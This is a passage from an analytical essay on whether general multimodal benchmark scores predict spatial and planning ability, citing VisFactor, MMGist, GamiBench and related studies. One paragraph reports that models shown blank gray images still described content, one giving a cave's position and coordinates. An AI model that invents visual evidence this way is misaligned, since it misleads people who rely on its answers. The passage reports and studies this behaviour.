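Seven of the eight trained models scored below the base model, but that count exaggerates the decline, because two of the seven were within 0.2 points of it. The trained models also reasoned before answering, while the base model answered directly. When the base model had to reason first too, it scored three points lower, and six of the eight trained models beat it. The extra training seems to have left spatial ability about where it was. That still counts against the general-ability theory, if the training did raise mathematics scores as its developers intended.

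Kancheti and colleagues also replaced every image with a plain gray one and added the option "cannot determine from the image". The base model chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly and 43% of the time when it reasoned first. GThinker chose it only 6% of the time. One model, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, described the cave's position in the gray image and gave coordinates. Reasoning in words evidently made these models more likely to answer without visual evidence.

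The effect is much smaller in stronger models. GPT-5 scored 69.0% when it reasoned in writing and 69.7% when it didn't, and GPT-4o gained half a point from reasoning. In MMGist, raising the reasoning effort of five closed models from low to high added 10.2 points in science and mathematics, 6.2 in expert knowledge and 2.0 in spatial understanding. A higher reasoning setting can therefore raise a model's score noticeably on MMMU-type items but hardly at all on spatial ones.

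Reasoning appears more helpful on other tests. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) reports that people scored 95% on its test and that only reasoning models came close. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24%, where chance is 17%, and many open models scored close to zero. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Reasoning may help capable models with difficult spatial questions but harm small models on simple ones.

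*M2-Reasoning* (2025) used 100,000 examples of general reasoning and 26,200 of spatial reasoning in its reinforcement-learning stage, with a different reward for each type of task. It reported leading results in both areas, so the two skills can improve together in one model, though this apparently required training specific to each.

### The missing comparison with planning

The evidence so far concerns spatial scores. A direct test of whether general scores predict planning scores would give the same models a planning test and MMMU or SEED-Bench, then correlate the results. Published comparisons of this kind seem to be scarce. The nearest is VisFactor. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, using 20 parts of a set of psychological tests published in 1976. A 2026 revision covers 39 models. The best, GPT-5.5, scored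 55.9%, compared with 78.8% for university students.

VisFactor scores correlated at 0.81 with MMMU-Pro scores but only weakly with scores on GamiBench, a test of planning origami folds. This suggests that a test can correlate strongly with MMMU-Pro and still be a poor predictor of planning ability. It doesn't show how MMMU-Pro and GamiBench relate, because they could correlate at up to 0.59 even if VisFactor and GamiBench had zero correlation and all three tests were run on the same models.

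VisFactor includes a planning task, the Map Planning Test, in which the model has to find a workable route on a map. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost tied on VisFactor overall, with 55.9% and 54.0%, but on map planning GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35%. The scores come in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions, and the gap is far too large to be chance on that many. GPT-5.5 scored 0% on the other task in the same group, although the psychologists who designed the original tests intended both tasks to measure the same ability.

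These gaps occur in a test with high internal consistency. Yuan, Liu and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 out of 1. Alpha is a standard measure of how well the parts of a test agree, but it rises with the number of parts. If they calculated it over the 20 tasks, 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.44, so a model could easily be good at most tasks and bad at planning.

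Seven models appear in both VisFactor and MMGist, so a rough version of the missing comparison is possible. The rank correlation between their expert knowledge scores, which come from MMMU and MMMU-Pro items, and their map planning scores is 0.43. Seven models are far too few for a conclusion. The true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9, which is consistent with both the general-ability theory and no relationship between the scores. The low agreement between overall and screenshot rankings in MMT-Bench is another reason to doubt that general scores predict planning scores, but the screenshot tasks only resemble planning.

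### Three faulty inferences

People who read benchmark scores are likely to make three mistakes with them.

A high general score makes spatial skill more likely, as the comparison of pairs in MMGist shows, but doesn't measure it. A model can earn much of its MMMU score with knowledge, and position questions carry less than a tenth of the weight in the total MME score. Predicting from general scores would have overestimated GPT-5's spatial skill in MMGist.

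A low planning score does not show that a model is generally incompetent. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about a third of the map planning questions but had the highest average of the 27 models in MMGist. One wrong step also makes a whole plan fail, so a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes only 48% of seven-step plans. A low score may also come from misreading the picture or, as with GPT-5.5 in MazeBench, from running the model without reasoning.

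Models with similar average scores can also have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B average 47.2 and 46.8 across MMGist's seven abilities, but Claude leads by 22 points on expert knowledge and Qwen leads by 15 on spatial understanding.

An average over spatial tests alone has the same weakness. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), a study of how models represent space internally, reports that a version of the model NVILA scored 93.8% on a depth test and 62.9% on a spatial relations test. In the study by Kancheti and colleagues, TreeVGR averaged 1.6 points below its base model, but it was 9.1 points better on MindCube and 8.6 points worse on the 3D part of CV-Bench.
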